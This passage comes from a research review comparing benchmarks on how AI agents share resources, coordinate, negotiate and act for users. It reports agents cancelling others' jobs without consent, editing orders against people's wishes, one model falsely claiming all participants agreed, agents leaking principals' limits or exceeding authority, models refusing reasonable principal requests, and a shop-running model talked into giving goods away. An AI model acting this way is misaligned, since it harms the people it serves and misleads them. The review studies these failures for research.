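A change of 0.08 also doesn't show that the models' values are easy to shift. The original instructions already asked for fairness, without specifying how much it should count. When an order to be fair is added, the model learns that the person in charge cares about fairness more than the first version suggested, and a good assistant should adjust.

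### Shorter answers

The same paper reports that models become more utilitarian when they reason less. The researchers asked nine models to explain each choice very briefly, and then in a single short sentence. Inequality rose for eight of the nine when they were limited to one sentence. DeepSeek V3's Gini coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.58 as its answers shrank from about 360 tokens to 45.

Output did not rise with inequality. On average, the return was slightly lower than without the limit. It increased for five models, in two cases by about one point or less, and fell for four. Hunyuan-TurboS did worst, with its Gini coefficient rising from 0.55 to 0.74 while its return fell by about a third. The models gave work to fewer residents without choosing better ones, which looks more like a habit of returning to familiar names than a preference for output.

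The limit also didn't shorten every model's answers. Answers from o3 stayed at about 365 tokens, yet its Gini coefficient rose from 0.57 to 0.60, so changes of that size may be chance. The abstract of the July 2026 version of *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, published in the findings of a computational linguistics conference, still reports that persuasion easily changes the models' allocations but no longer mentions length limits.

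### Why the roster and the town disagree

The choice of models can't explain the difference. Eight models appear in both benchmarks, including GPT-4.1, which scored 0.00 (full equality) on the roster but, as mayor, shared jobs about as unevenly as if six of the twelve residents had done them all. The difference must come from the tasks, which differ in several ways at once.

| | Roster | Town |
|---|---|---|
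| Goals in the instructions | Revenue and equal pay, without weights | Assign work "fairly and efficiently" |
| Who gets work | All four workers in every period | One of twelve residents for each job |
| What the model can see | Earlier periods and its own notes | Every resident's number of jobs and returns, and the Gini coefficient |
| Result of choosing a weak worker | Lower revenue | Often a failed job, which the model can reassign |
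| Cost of equality | About 30% of the greatest revenue | 68% of the return of the highest-return rule |
| Runs with a single goal | Yes | No |

Both sets of instructions mention fairness or equality, so the town's mayors didn't simply overlook it. But the roster's instructions specify equal pay, while the town's ask for fairness and tell the mayor to consider the members' capabilities and work performance. A mayor could reasonably conclude that better workers deserve more jobs, which is the by-output rule from the bonus sheet. A model that follows "equal pay" literally and takes "fairly" to mean "by merit" would produce both results without any change in its values.

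This seems to me the most likely single cause, and it would be cheap to check. 

Feedback explains less. After each assignment, the mayor gets a table of everyone's job counts and the Gini coefficient, with a note that a higher coefficient means more inequality. This makes inequality easy to see. The mayor sees only the last three rounds in full, but the table is cumulative, so the mayor doesn't need to remember how many jobs each person has had.

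The cost of equality could explain GPT-4.1's behaviour in the town only if the model was responding to a return that it never achieved. People tend to give up on equality when it becomes expensive, and sharing jobs almost equally in the town brings a return of 38.9, compared with 122.2 for the rule that picks the highest earners. That is a loss of 68%, more than twice the loss on the roster. But GPT-4.1 earned only 61.7. Equal sharing would have reduced that by 37%, not much more than the 30% that it gave up on the roster.

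Part of the conflict comes from the measures. Everyone on the roster works in every period, so everyone gets paid even under the most productive assignment. In the invented roster, always giving the large tasks to the most productive workers produces a Gini coefficient of 0.36. Kimi K2 had the same coefficient in the town, the lowest of the 20 mayors. A coefficient of 0.36 would therefore count as pure output-seeking on one benchmark and as the strongest concern for equality on the other.

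We can put the results on a common scale by scoring the town's fewest-jobs rule as 0 and its highest-return rule as 1, with inequality and return weighted equally. GPT-4.1 scores 0.47 in the town and 0.00 on the roster, while GPT-5 scores 0.42 and 0.23. These figures are rough, because the two rules aren't the true extremes and the roster's score may weight its two goals differently. They suggest that GPT-5's town and roster results conflict only mildly, while GPT-4.1's remain far apart.

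Failure also works differently in the two tasks. When the roster gives a large task to a weak worker, the model sees lower revenue for that period. When the mayor gives a job to a weak resident, the mayor is often told first that the resident has unfortunately not completed the task. The cost counts against the mayor's return, and the mayor has to choose somebody else. Each job also arrives as a separate question about who can solve it, so a model that answers each question sensibly will keep naming the same few residents. The inequality builds up over a hundred rounds without the model ever choosing it. On the roster, the model fills all four places at once, so it can see that giving one worker a large task means giving another a small one.

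Researchers could separate this explanation from the others by having the mayors assign jobs in batches of twelve. If the mayors then spread the work more evenly among the same residents under the same instructions, most of the inequality would come from deciding one job at a time.

The town had no single-goal runs, which makes all of this harder to settle. Nobody told the mayors to maximize the return and ignore fairness, so a return of 62 might be the best GPT-4.1 could do, or GPT-4.1 might have given up some return for equality. Nobody told them to share the jobs equally either, although the table of job counts makes that easy. On the roster, the competence score covers both cases.

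Finally, the mayor may not see the residents as people. The instructions call them members of a team in a small town, but then list their scores on tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions for language models, and describe one test as measuring "the model's ability to follow explicit formatting instructions". A capable model could easily conclude that it is sending questions to other AI systems. Equal income for software is a strange goal, and a model that ignored it might still share work evenly among human staff. Replacing the code names and test scores with human names and work records, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the inequality depends on the residents seeming like software.

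## Who gets what when several people's agents draw on one resource?

The mayor and the roster manager each decide how to divide work for a whole group. If each person instead sends their own agent to a shared budget or calendar, no single model decides the split. It depends on what all the agents do or fail to do, and it can be lopsided even when no agent was aiming for that.

Paliskara and colleagues compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where several people want more from a shared resource than it can provide. A coordinator is one agent that serves everyone. In a team, each person has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. A silent team is the same, except that its agents can't send messages. The coordinator faces the same requests and shortage as the team, so the gap between their results shows what a group loses when everyone has a separate agent.

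| Setting | Scenarios | What people share | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 25 | Tokens for overnight jobs, among 4 to 16 researchers | Value of the finished jobs |
| Merge queue | 3 | Testing machines before a software release, among 4 engineers | Value of the changes that make the release |
| Clinic | 24 | A full appointment calendar, among 17 to 52 callers | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked |
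| Group orders and bookings | 25 | A food budget or the price of a house, among 4 to 16 people | Whether the final order honours one person's request |

The experiments used up to five models per setting: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in its Sol and Terra versions, and Qwen3.8 Max. Most scenarios ran at least 20 times for each arrangement. On average, teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. None of the four scores measures fairness, so the evidence about who got what comes mostly from logs of cancelled jobs, missed patients and edited orders.

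### One night's budget

In the token scenario described earlier, four researchers' jobs need almost three times the budget of 100 million tokens. The jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after about 312 of the 900 minutes they need. If no agent intervenes, each person's work stops about a third done, and nobody has a finished result. An evenness index would still give a perfect score, because everyone received the same share of the tokens they asked for.

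Getting useful results overnight therefore requires cutting somebody's work. Running all forty launch tests would take 72 million tokens. The remaining 28 million would cover five of another researcher's ten experiments, and the two people with less pressing work would get nothing.

Teams rarely managed such a plan. Across all 25 scenarios, Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best achievable value, compared with 64% for an Opus 5 coordinator. Sonnet 5 teams reached 12%, compared with 32% for a Sonnet 5 coordinator. Silent teams reached 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

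Many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In larger teams, lower scores were associated with fewer active agents, later starts and, above all, more tokens spent on jobs that never finished. These associations don't establish causes, but they are consistent with how the budget works, since waiting leaves everyone worse off.

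### Cutting someone else's job

The system lets any agent cancel any job and records who did it. Paliskara and colleagues counted a takeover whenever an agent stopped another person's job without asking the owner first or telling them afterwards. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models took over jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Opus 5 never did it.

Runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so total output and fair treatment conflict here. An agent that cancels a low-priority job frees tokens for work that can still finish, but the job's owner bears the whole loss and had no say. A score based on total value records only the gain in output.

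The comparison doesn't show that acting without consent helped. Every run with a takeover had at least one active agent, while many of the other runs may have had mostly idle agents. An agent that asked first might have done just as well. Opus 5 teams also had no takeovers and scored more than twice as high as Sonnet 5 teams.

Opus 5 spread results more evenly among the four users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did, as measured by the Jain index. Paliskara and colleagues take this to mean that some models prioritize fairness, but an agent that never touches other people's jobs will tend to produce even results whether or not it considers fairness. The researchers also left out runs in which all four users got nothing, even though those results are equal. The best plan is itself uneven, because some of the work can wait.

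Teams did better with a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to decide how to use the budget. Every version of this setup beat the leaderless team at every group size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With four or eight users, a lead told to rank work strictly by value also beat the coordinator.

That last result may reflect a difference in instructions. The lead's brief included the warning that "an even split that finishes nothing helps nobody", while the coordinator's request asked it to do its best for everyone. Some of the coordinator's shortfall could therefore come from trying to give each person something rather than from poor planning. Running the coordinator with the lead's brief would show how much.

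In the merge queue, four engineers each want a software change tested and released before a deadline, but the testing machines can't handle all four. Opus 5 teams released 81% of the value of the best plan and Sonnet 5 teams released 78%, compared with 92% and 93% for their coordinators. When two changes were both released, the coordinators put the more valuable one first at least 97% of the time, while the teams did so 19% to 49% of the time. An engineer's place in a team's queue therefore had little to do with the value of their change.

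Some agents may have understated the value of their own engineers' changes. One set of instructions asked the agents to agree on an order by value. The researchers then added a rule that defined value as the consequences the engineer had described and told agents not to play down their own change because of details in the code. In the hardest scenario, this rule raised the Opus 5 teams from 81% to 100% of the best plan. It barely changed Sonnet 5's result, and the researchers ran it only five times per scenario.

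### Urgent patients and routine appointments

The clinic's calendar is full, so to book an urgent patient, an agent must move a routine appointment, find the displaced patient another time and tell them. A run succeeds for an urgent patient only if they get a slot by their deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one. The office instructs agents to assign same-day slots by clinical need and allows any agent to move a routine booking to make room.

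In half of the scenarios, one call contains all the facts that make a patient's need urgent, while in the other half those facts are spread over several calls. For instance, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin phones to move next week's blood test. An hour later his daughter phones about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic. The clinic tests warfarin patients on the day they start such a drug, so he needs an appointment today. In a team, a different agent takes each call.

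The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Model | Coordinator, facts in one call | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts scattered | Team, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

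Scattering the facts widened the gap most for the two GPT models. Opus 5's gap was about the same whether or not the facts were scattered, so missing information can't be its main problem. When Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent knew every relevant fact by the end of the run in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for Sonnet 5.

A list of missed patients would suggest that the agents favoured people who already had appointments. Opus 5 agents mostly gave missed patients a slot on a later day instead of moving a routine visit. Sonnet 5 agents mostly offered an alternative, such as the waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. This could reflect a reluctance to take an appointment away from a patient who already has one, which many people would share.

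The effect of extra instructions points more towards poor follow-through. The researchers told every agent to check today's booked appointments before ending a call without a booking, to act on news about a patient even when it came from a relative, and to book before doing anything else. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. The instructions mostly told the agents how to apply a priority rule they already had. The coordinators, which had success rates of 84.3% and 74.2%, did not get these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed single agent.

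Letting agents message one another could even lower their success rate. On the runs that both arrangements completed, Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could. Sending a message ends an agent's turn, so an agent that consults a colleague before booking may find the slot gone. Agents that couldn't send messages could still leave notes on patients' records.

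The comparison probably favours the coordinator a little, because Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. They wanted to make sure that failures came from coordination, but the screening also selected problems that suit a single agent.

### The request that arrived too late

In the group orders, one person has a wish that affects everyone else. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. One of them has celiac disease, and his notes ask the team not to spend the shared money on gluten-free meals for him, because two plain side dishes will do. An order that respects this costs $91.90, with $15.40 spent on him and $24.50, $25.50 and $26.50 on the others. An agent that upgraded his meal would make the split more equal but ignore his request. In some of the travel scenarios, someone offers to pay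 more than an even share so that the others pay less.

The coordinator honoured the request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5, while teams did so in 44% and 37%. The coordinator's rate was also about twice the teams' rate with the two GPT models included.

The person's agent nearly always passed on the request, which reached the inbox of the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs across the four models. But an agent sees new messages only when its current turn ends, so one that fills the cart and pays in a single turn never sees them. The paying agent saw the request before paying in only 47% to 67% of runs. When it did, the final order met the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't.

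Other agents also edited the order against the person's wishes in 65% to 77% of runs. With the Claude models, about 97% of the edits to another person's items came before that person's agent had sent any message. The editing agents mostly hadn't heard what the person wanted and hadn't asked. House rules that forbade such edits without prior agreement raised the Claude teams' results to 58% and 61%, but more than 90% of the remaining edits came too early, even though the agents knew the rule.

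The researchers then reran runs that had failed, with different safeguards. The table gives the percentage that honoured the request the second time.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 30.3 |
| Only one lead agent can pay | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| Nobody can pay while they have unread messages | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| The same check, plus notes on each person's items and their agent's approval | 78.9 | 72.0 |

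Many failures went away without any change, so luck matters a lot. The check for unread messages added a further 28 points or so for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. It gives no instruction about fairness or whose wishes should count, and a model could still override the person after reading the message. So in many of the failed runs, the agent paid too early rather than having a settled preference against the request.

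The final split alone can't reliably show a model's idea of fairness, because unread messages, idle agents and hasty payments can all produce a split that looks like deliberate favouritism. A log can be used to distinguish these causes if it records what each agent knew when it acted. Missed messages don't explain everything, though, because teams honoured requests less often than the coordinator did even when the paying agent had seen them.

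### When every agent makes the same good choice

Agents can also waste a shared resource even when all of them have the right information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and two simulated servers, A and B. Server A was down at first and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. The researchers told each agent only to finish its own job before the deadline.

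In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round to go. A could process six and B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

Sending seven jobs to A and two to B completes eight. Sending all nine to A completes only six and leaves B idle, and a lottery decides which three people miss out. Unlike with the bonus sheet, nobody gains from their loss.

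The researchers showed the agents a record of a job that had just succeeded at A. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then sent every job there, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna sent nearly every one. All four completed about six jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent most jobs to the smaller server and completed 4.88 on average.

Self-interest doesn't explain the crowding at A. An agent that expects the other eight to choose A has a 6/9 chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B, so a self-interested agent should choose B. If all nine knew the capacities and the number of competitors and acted in their own interest, they would choose A about 81% of the time and complete 7.29 jobs on average. Agents that choose independently, each with the same probability of choosing A, can complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, which none of the five models reached.

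The agents received identical instructions and couldn't see each other's choices, so whatever made one pick A made the rest pick it too. Telling Haiku and Luna that nine agents remained didn't solve the problem. Giving each agent a random number, with no explanation, helped some models. The table gives the average number of completed jobs.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different number for each agent |
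|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Ezaki and colleagues used the same set of numbers in the last two columns and changed only which agents were grouped together. Sol and Gemini chose server A at about the same rate under both groupings, so the groups did better because their members no longer all made the same choice. Opus 5.5 refused many requests that contained a number, which makes its result hard to interpret.

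The setting has only two servers and no communication, and agents for different people would rarely have identical instructions. But people who use the same model for similar errands may give their agents nearly identical ones, and each might think their agent had chosen sensibly. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating agent that assigns jobs one at a time, though they didn't test it.

### Shared lakes and pastures

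The first studies of shared resources used simpler simulations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a fishing lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the stock left after each month's catch doubles up to that limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can take ten tons a month indefinitely. The stock shrinks if they take more than 50 tons in total, and it collapses if it falls below five. Other versions use a pasture and a polluted river.

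The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Many others exhausted it within about a month. Piatti and colleagues also scored equality using the Gini coefficient, where 100 means equal catches. Llama 3 70B scored 90.7, although it never got past the first month. As with the token budget, the agents failed as a group but got quite equal shares.

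Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the models' inability to foresee the long-term effects of their actions on the group. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. A prompt that made them consider what would happen if everyone did the same also helped. Curvo and Dragomir (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models could cooperate sustainably even without that prompt, but smaller ones could not.

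In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents drew on a similar pool of money. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its maximum, but it collapsed earlier and more often as power became more unequal.

Newer models still struggle when a shortage means someone has to lose. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in groups of five agents sharing the fishery. In some runs, the agents could write and vote on binding rules. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, but in the harshest version the lake eventually yielded only 28, enough for four agents. A group could succeed by voting out a member, since Rehm counted only starvation as failure. Groups succeeded in 2.5% of runs with rule-making and in none without it.

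The agents proposed rules that would remove an agent, then voted those rules down. Rehm replayed the vote on one such rule with small changes. The rule passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would go, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Starting with 100 units in a common fund raised success to 27.5%, nearly always with all five agents still in the group. The groups were reluctant to say who should lose out, and this often left everyone worse off.

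### One agent for everybody

The coordinator did better in *Worse Together*, but a single agent serving a group has to keep track of who wants what and decide what to do when their wishes conflict. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in this role, with simulated users. When the users' requests conflicted, nearly all models carried out the instructions less accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86% to 62%. GLM-5.3, the strongest model overall, fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

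The benchmark measures something narrower than fairness because it fixes in advance who should win. A request from someone with more authority overrides a conflicting one from someone with less, so a model loses points if it sides with a junior engineer against the chief executive. Yang and colleagues say that this ranking is a benchmark setting and that a real organization should derive authority from an explicit policy. The benchmark largely doesn't test how a model treats conflicting requests from people of equal standing.

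The meeting task gives equal weight to everyone required to attend. The agent has to collect people's availability and find a time that suits them all. GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate at 80.1%, with 85.2% when people stated all their constraints at once and 75.0% when they revealed only some at first. Llama 3 70B often fixed a time before asking for missing availability, and once said that everyone agreed although one participant had reported a conflict. A single agent, like a team, can therefore exclude someone by deciding too early.

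Sharing an assistant also puts people's private information at risk. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting restricted information fell from 99.7% in the first round of a conversation to 91.1% in the tenth. According to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, assistants in shared settings have mistaken one speaker for another and used one person's history to personalize answers for someone else.

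Giving each person a separate assistant can keep their information private, but the other assistants then know less about how a plan burdens that person. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five assistants, each managing one person's calendar. They had to schedule five meetings by moving errands and earlier appointments, some of which were much more burdensome to move than others. Each person's excess burden is their burden minus what they would bear in the least burdensome possible schedule. The unfairness score is the average distance between each person's excess burden and the group's mean. If one of five people has an excess of 3 and the others have none, the mean is 0.6 and the score is (2.4 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 0.96.

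When errands differed in cost, the score was 1.38 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.96 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.63 for Llama 4 Maverick. Zou and colleagues conclude that silence can protect privacy but deprive the other assistants of the cost information they need to share the burden fairly.

That is plausible for GPT-5.4 Mini, which revealed little and had the least even burden. But Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least of all seven models and had the most even burden, while DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the most and had the second least even. Across models, revealing more did not go with a more even burden. The groups also mixed different models, so each score partly reflects how the other assistants behaved. An assistant could disclose exactly how inconvenient an errand is to move, and its user could still bear most of the burden because the other assistants did not take that into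 account.

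## Whose share do models protect when they act for one side?

The five assistants in *CalBench* each served one person, but they all had the same meetings to schedule. In a negotiation, both sides may want a deal but on opposite terms. When a model acts for one side, every concession it makes costs that side money.

Generosity means something different when a model acts for one side, because a purchasing agent that pays a supplier $20 more than it had to bears none of the cost. The firm it works for may see the overpayment as carelessness. The firm could have good reasons to treat the supplier well, but it would usually expect to make that decision itself.

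We can score a deal as a split, much like an offer in a game. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a product and the seller would accept $60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, so the price divides $40 between them. At a price of p dollars, the buyer's share is

(100 − p) / (100 − 60)

At $92, the buyer keeps $8 of the $40, or 20%, and the seller gets the other 80%. A price of $80 would split the $40 evenly.

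The buyer's agent knows the $100 limit but usually not the $60, so it can't aim for an even split of the difference. It may treat $92 as a good result because it is under the limit. Weak bargaining is therefore a third possible reason for a price that favours the seller, besides generosity and caution about losing the deal.

### Its own money or a user's

The ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse an offer and leave both with nothing, is a simple test of whether models treat a user's money differently from their own. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose splits of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself in some runs and in others advised a user who wrote that they had the money to divide and asked how much to propose. The other player was either a person or an AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times.

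The table gives each model's average offer and how the offer changed with the situation, in percentage points.

| Model | Average offer | Change when advising a user | Change when the responder is a person | Change for each tenfold rise in the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 33.1% | −12.8 | +27.2 | −4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −1.1 (not significant) | −23.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10.2 | +6.8 | +0.1 (not significant) |
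| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −5.3 | +12.9 | −15.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −71.6 | −1.8 (not significant) | −6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +0.9 (not significant) | +6.6 | −5.5 |

Four of the six models were less generous with a user's money than with their own. Llama 3.3 70B changed most. When it played for itself against another AI for $10, it offered about 92% of the money, but its offers were about 72 percentage points lower when it advised a user. This is partly reasonable, because a user has a use for the money and a model doesn't. But Llama's offers when it played for itself were almost no guide to what it would recommend to a user.

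Lower offers did not always help the user, because a responder can refuse them. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much of the attainable money each proposer would lose, assuming that a person refuses any offer below 25%. When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI, it lost 96% because it gave nearly everything away. When it advised a user facing a person, the loss was about 83%, apparently because most of its suggested offers were below 25%. GPT-5 mini, which came closest to the textbook answer, told users facing a person to offer about 3.5%, which lost 92% of the attainable money.

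The estimate is less convincing when the responder is an AI. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that an AI refuses anything below the average minimum that the same model named as responder. GPT-5 mini advised offering about 0.7% to an AI and named a minimum of about 0.8% as responder in the same situation, so a gap of about 0.1 percentage points counted as losing the whole sum.

The models' written explanations suggest that many generous offers were attempts to avoid refusal. Araujo and Uhlig found that models mostly mentioned fairness as a way to get an offer accepted. Mistral, for example, advised a user facing an AI to keep $1 and give away $9, saying this made some payment more likely. That is a poor strategy for the user and has little to do with concern for the other side. However, five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the test had models give one number, with no bargaining.

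### Bargaining and scheduling for a user

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests how agents decide when to push back and when to settle in two negotiation settings, each with up to ten rounds of messages. In the marketplace task, an agent buys one product for a user from a seller's agent. Each side has a private price limit, and the seller always opens above the buyer's. In the calendar task, an agent receives a meeting request and has to agree on a time with the requester's agent.

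Microsoft scored the share of the available value that the agent won for its user. For a purchase, the formula above gives this share. For a meeting, the agent knows how much its user values each slot, and the other side values the slots in the opposite order. If the slots free on both calendars are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to the user, booking the 0.6 slot scores (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.63.

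The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All four almost always closed the deal or booked the meeting. In the marketplace, they settled at or near a score of zero, which would mean paying almost $100 in the example with limits of $60 and $100.

An even split would have scored 0.5, so fairness can't explain this result. Nor can a general tendency to concede easily, because Gemini 3 Flash played every seller and one of the four buyers, and it won nearly all the value when it sold and gave nearly all of it away when it bought. The order of play may matter more. The seller opened above the buyer's limit, so the bargaining started outside the range of possible deals and ended at the nearest edge. A researcher could check this by letting the buyer open. Telling the buyer's agent that the seller would accept $60 would then show whether it aims for $80 or $61.

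Microsoft also scored the agents' diligence by comparing each step with a fixed procedure of gathering information, opening with a favourable position and conceding only when better options have run out. GPT-4.1 did poorly on both this measure and outcome in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three models followed the procedure at least half the time in roughly 90% of tasks but still got poor prices.

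In a second version of the test, the researchers told the agents to consult every available source and push for the best outcome for the user. GPT-5.4 improved most, by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, where that is worth about $5 with $40 at stake. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Not keeping to the user's side can therefore explain only part of the agents' shortfall.

The calendar results were better, though Microsoft reports that the agents settled below the midpoint on average. It also reports that Gemini 3 Flash was both careful and successful, scoring at least 0.5, in 90% of calendar tasks. If the two figures describe the same runs, Gemini's average must have been at least 0.45, which is close to an even split. Most models scored lower when the other agent tried to manipulate them.

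Agents may also fail to compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents look for businesses. Between 80% and 100% of those agents accepted the first proposal they received. Businesses in this market gained more from answering quickly than from offering a better deal.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, 2026) blame the way developers train assistants to be transparent, agreeable and eager to reach consensus, which makes them pleasant to use but easy to beat in a negotiation. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling, including Microsoft's two. When the model was the buyer, 3% of its opening bids were below its target price before training and 78% were afterwards. The trained model's score averaged 0.627 across the six settings, slightly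 above GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613).

A model that small could match much larger ones, so much of the weakness seems to come from a lack of practice at bargaining. The experiment doesn't show that agreeableness caused the weakness, since practice would probably have improved the model whether or not agreeableness was the cause.

### Secrets, limits and permission

An agent can also lose its principal's share by revealing private information. If a car seller's agent mentions that the seller would take $12,000, the buyer has no reason to pay the advertised $15,000. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a 75-item benchmark built around such situations. In each item, the tested model receives a briefing with private facts and limits, then talks with another language model that probes, flatters or invents deadlines. Li works for Pine AI, which sells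 agents that negotiate bills by phone.

The benchmark includes requests from the principal, such as summarizing the principal's own notes, so that a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. A program searches the conversation for leaked facts, and two other language models judge whether the agent harmed its principal.

Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 of the items, five times each. Nine models harmed their principal in fewer than 20% of runs, and their failures were split fairly evenly between leaks and refusals of reasonable requests. GPT-5 mini failed in 54% of runs, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. These three hardly ever leaked, so they protected their principal's limit, but they were of little use to the principal because they refused reasonable requests in 67% of runs.

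Instructions helped some of the better models. Li and Shi wrote seven rules, including treating the other side as a stranger, declining without naming what is being withheld, and never making an offer at the principal's limit. In a single set of runs, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12%. They made the three refusing models worse. The rules also led models to mistake the principal for the other side. Labeling each message with its speaker reduced this error from 9 of 12 test cases to 3.

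Li and Shi conclude that the tradeoff between leaking less and refusing less is structural. They tried repeated training, reinforcement learning and more data, but none improved both at once. Those experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, so the tradeoff may not hold for larger ones.

In PrincipalBench, how much an agent loses by leaking information depends on which model plays the other side. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) replaces that model with a script. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, covers 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales, and plays each one with seven tactics. The scripted opponent concedes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each round. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and never improves on it.

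The principal also sets the agent's authority. A user might tell the agent to accept any refund of $160 or more, ask first about anything between $145 and $160, and never accept less than $145. In 30% of the situations, the simulated user raises this minimum partway through. In 10% of scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, and the agent should walk away.

A run counts as a faithful success if the outcome is right and the agent did not go below the limit, exceed its authority or reveal confidential information. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, and their success rates ranged from 6% to 75% (Gemma 4 26B). A simple program written with some knowledge of how the benchmark works reached 92%, so the tasks are solvable.

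The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of them breached at least one duty. The share was 18% for the best model and 96% for the worst. A firm that counted closed deals would have recorded the agreements with breaches as successes.

The models were much better at obeying a limit than at keeping it secret. Depending on the model, the agent agreed to a deal below the limit in 1% to 26% of runs and told the other side the limit in 2% to 80%. In one run, Gemma 4 26B demanded $165 on a customer's behalf but added that it needed at least $145, and the opponent paid $145.

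A leak like this loses much of the attainable gain under Liu's rules. When he added one sentence revealing the limit to the simple program's messages, its share of that gain fell from 0.70 to zero. Adding such a sentence to two language models' messages lowered their shares by about 0.3 in the runs that could be compared directly. He designed the opponent to be harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have been told, so these losses are a worst case. Even without extra leaks, the best model won only 0.32 of the attainable gain.

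Liu tried two remedies on Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the agent's duties made no significant difference. A program that blocked unauthorized agreements removed nearly all of them, but it didn't read messages, so the leaks continued. He did not test the leading commercial models, and he turned extended reasoning off or set it low in the models that have it. His results are therefore a better guide to small models deployed cheaply than to the best systems available.

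### A shop that gave things away

These benchmarks last a few messages, but an agent that runs a business makes thousands of small decisions about who gets what. In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees.

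According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers talked the model into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, sold metal cubes below cost, and turned down a chance to charge $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount if 99% of its customers were staff, the model accepted the point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

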